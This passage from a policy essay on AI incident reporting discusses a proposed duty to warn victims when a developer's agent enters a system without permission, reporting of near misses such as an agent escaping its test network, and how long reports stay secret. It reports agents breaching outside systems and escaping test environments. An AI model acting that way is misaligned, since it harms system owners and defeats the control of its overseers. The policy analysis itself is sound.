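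These are mostly reasons to design the duty carefully. It could apply only when the developer has good evidence that its agent got into a system without permission, and start when the developer can identify the owner. Sending a copy to the national cyber agency would help if the notice reaches the wrong person, because the agency can confirm that the warning is real and find the right person to call. Courts could bar the notice as evidence against the sender, as they will with CIRCIA reports, but still let the victim prove the same facts from logs. Seventy-two hours seems long enough, since the notice doesn't have to explain why the agent misbehaved.

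According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York's RAISE Act also gives victims no right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A new duty to warn victims would be stronger if they could claim for losses that a late warning caused.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent that gets out of its test network and stops there. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, and also incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Australia's review recommends that the government explore ways to encourage such reports. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) makes a similar case about the EU's threshold.

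Events in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence for this. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. One public report apparently prompted others to look. Thallam argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people in charge, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, a warning about one badly built test environment could, with little effort, help every developer with a similar one.

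The objection to a broad duty is that a small state office can't read a report on every incident, and by one count the leading developers have had tens of thousands. Such a duty might also discourage developers from looking for incidents, since a company that never reviews its logs finds no near misses to report.

Aviation has dealt with both problems fairly well. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. GovAI suggests testing a similar "safe harbor" for AI developers. The comparison isn't perfect, because thousands of pilots report to NASA and each has little to lose, while a handful of AI companies compete closely. Protection for honest reports would have to come with a duty to keep and review logs, or companies could still choose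 not to look for incidents.

Near misses don't need a 72-hour deadline, because no victim is waiting for the report. American exchanges already report minor intrusions to the SEC in quarterly batches, and AI developers could report their agents' near misses the same way. But if an agent got out through a flaw in software that others use, the developer should tell the software's maker immediately.

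### Secrecy

California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised totals. New York's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger computer security, so the public is unlikely to see full reports there either. The EU's AI Office must also protect confidential information.

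Some secrecy is justified. A report may describe an unfixed flaw or a method that others could copy, and companies may write more frankly if they don't expect their reports to become public. In 2023, dozens of security experts objected to the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour rule, warning that a government database of unfixed flaws would attract spies and that governments might use the flaws themselves. Partly because of these objections, the final act lets a response team delay passing on a report for good security reasons.

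But secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the laws work. GovAI observes that the public knows about the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, the breached companies and government evaluators. If a developer decides that an incident falls below the threshold, or an official agrees, outsiders can't check the reasoning. Annual summaries of the reports won't help much, because there are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to teach the others much would reveal which company it concerned. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the act's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, but only the officials who may read sealed reports can use them as evidence.

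Limiting how long reports stay secret would address most of these concerns. The regulator could keep a report confidential until the software's maker had fixed the flaw and the victim had secured its systems, and then publish an account of what went wrong. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make it easier for people to deal with harm from AI. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face suggests that a detailed public account is possible within a few months, although OpenAI chose what went into it.
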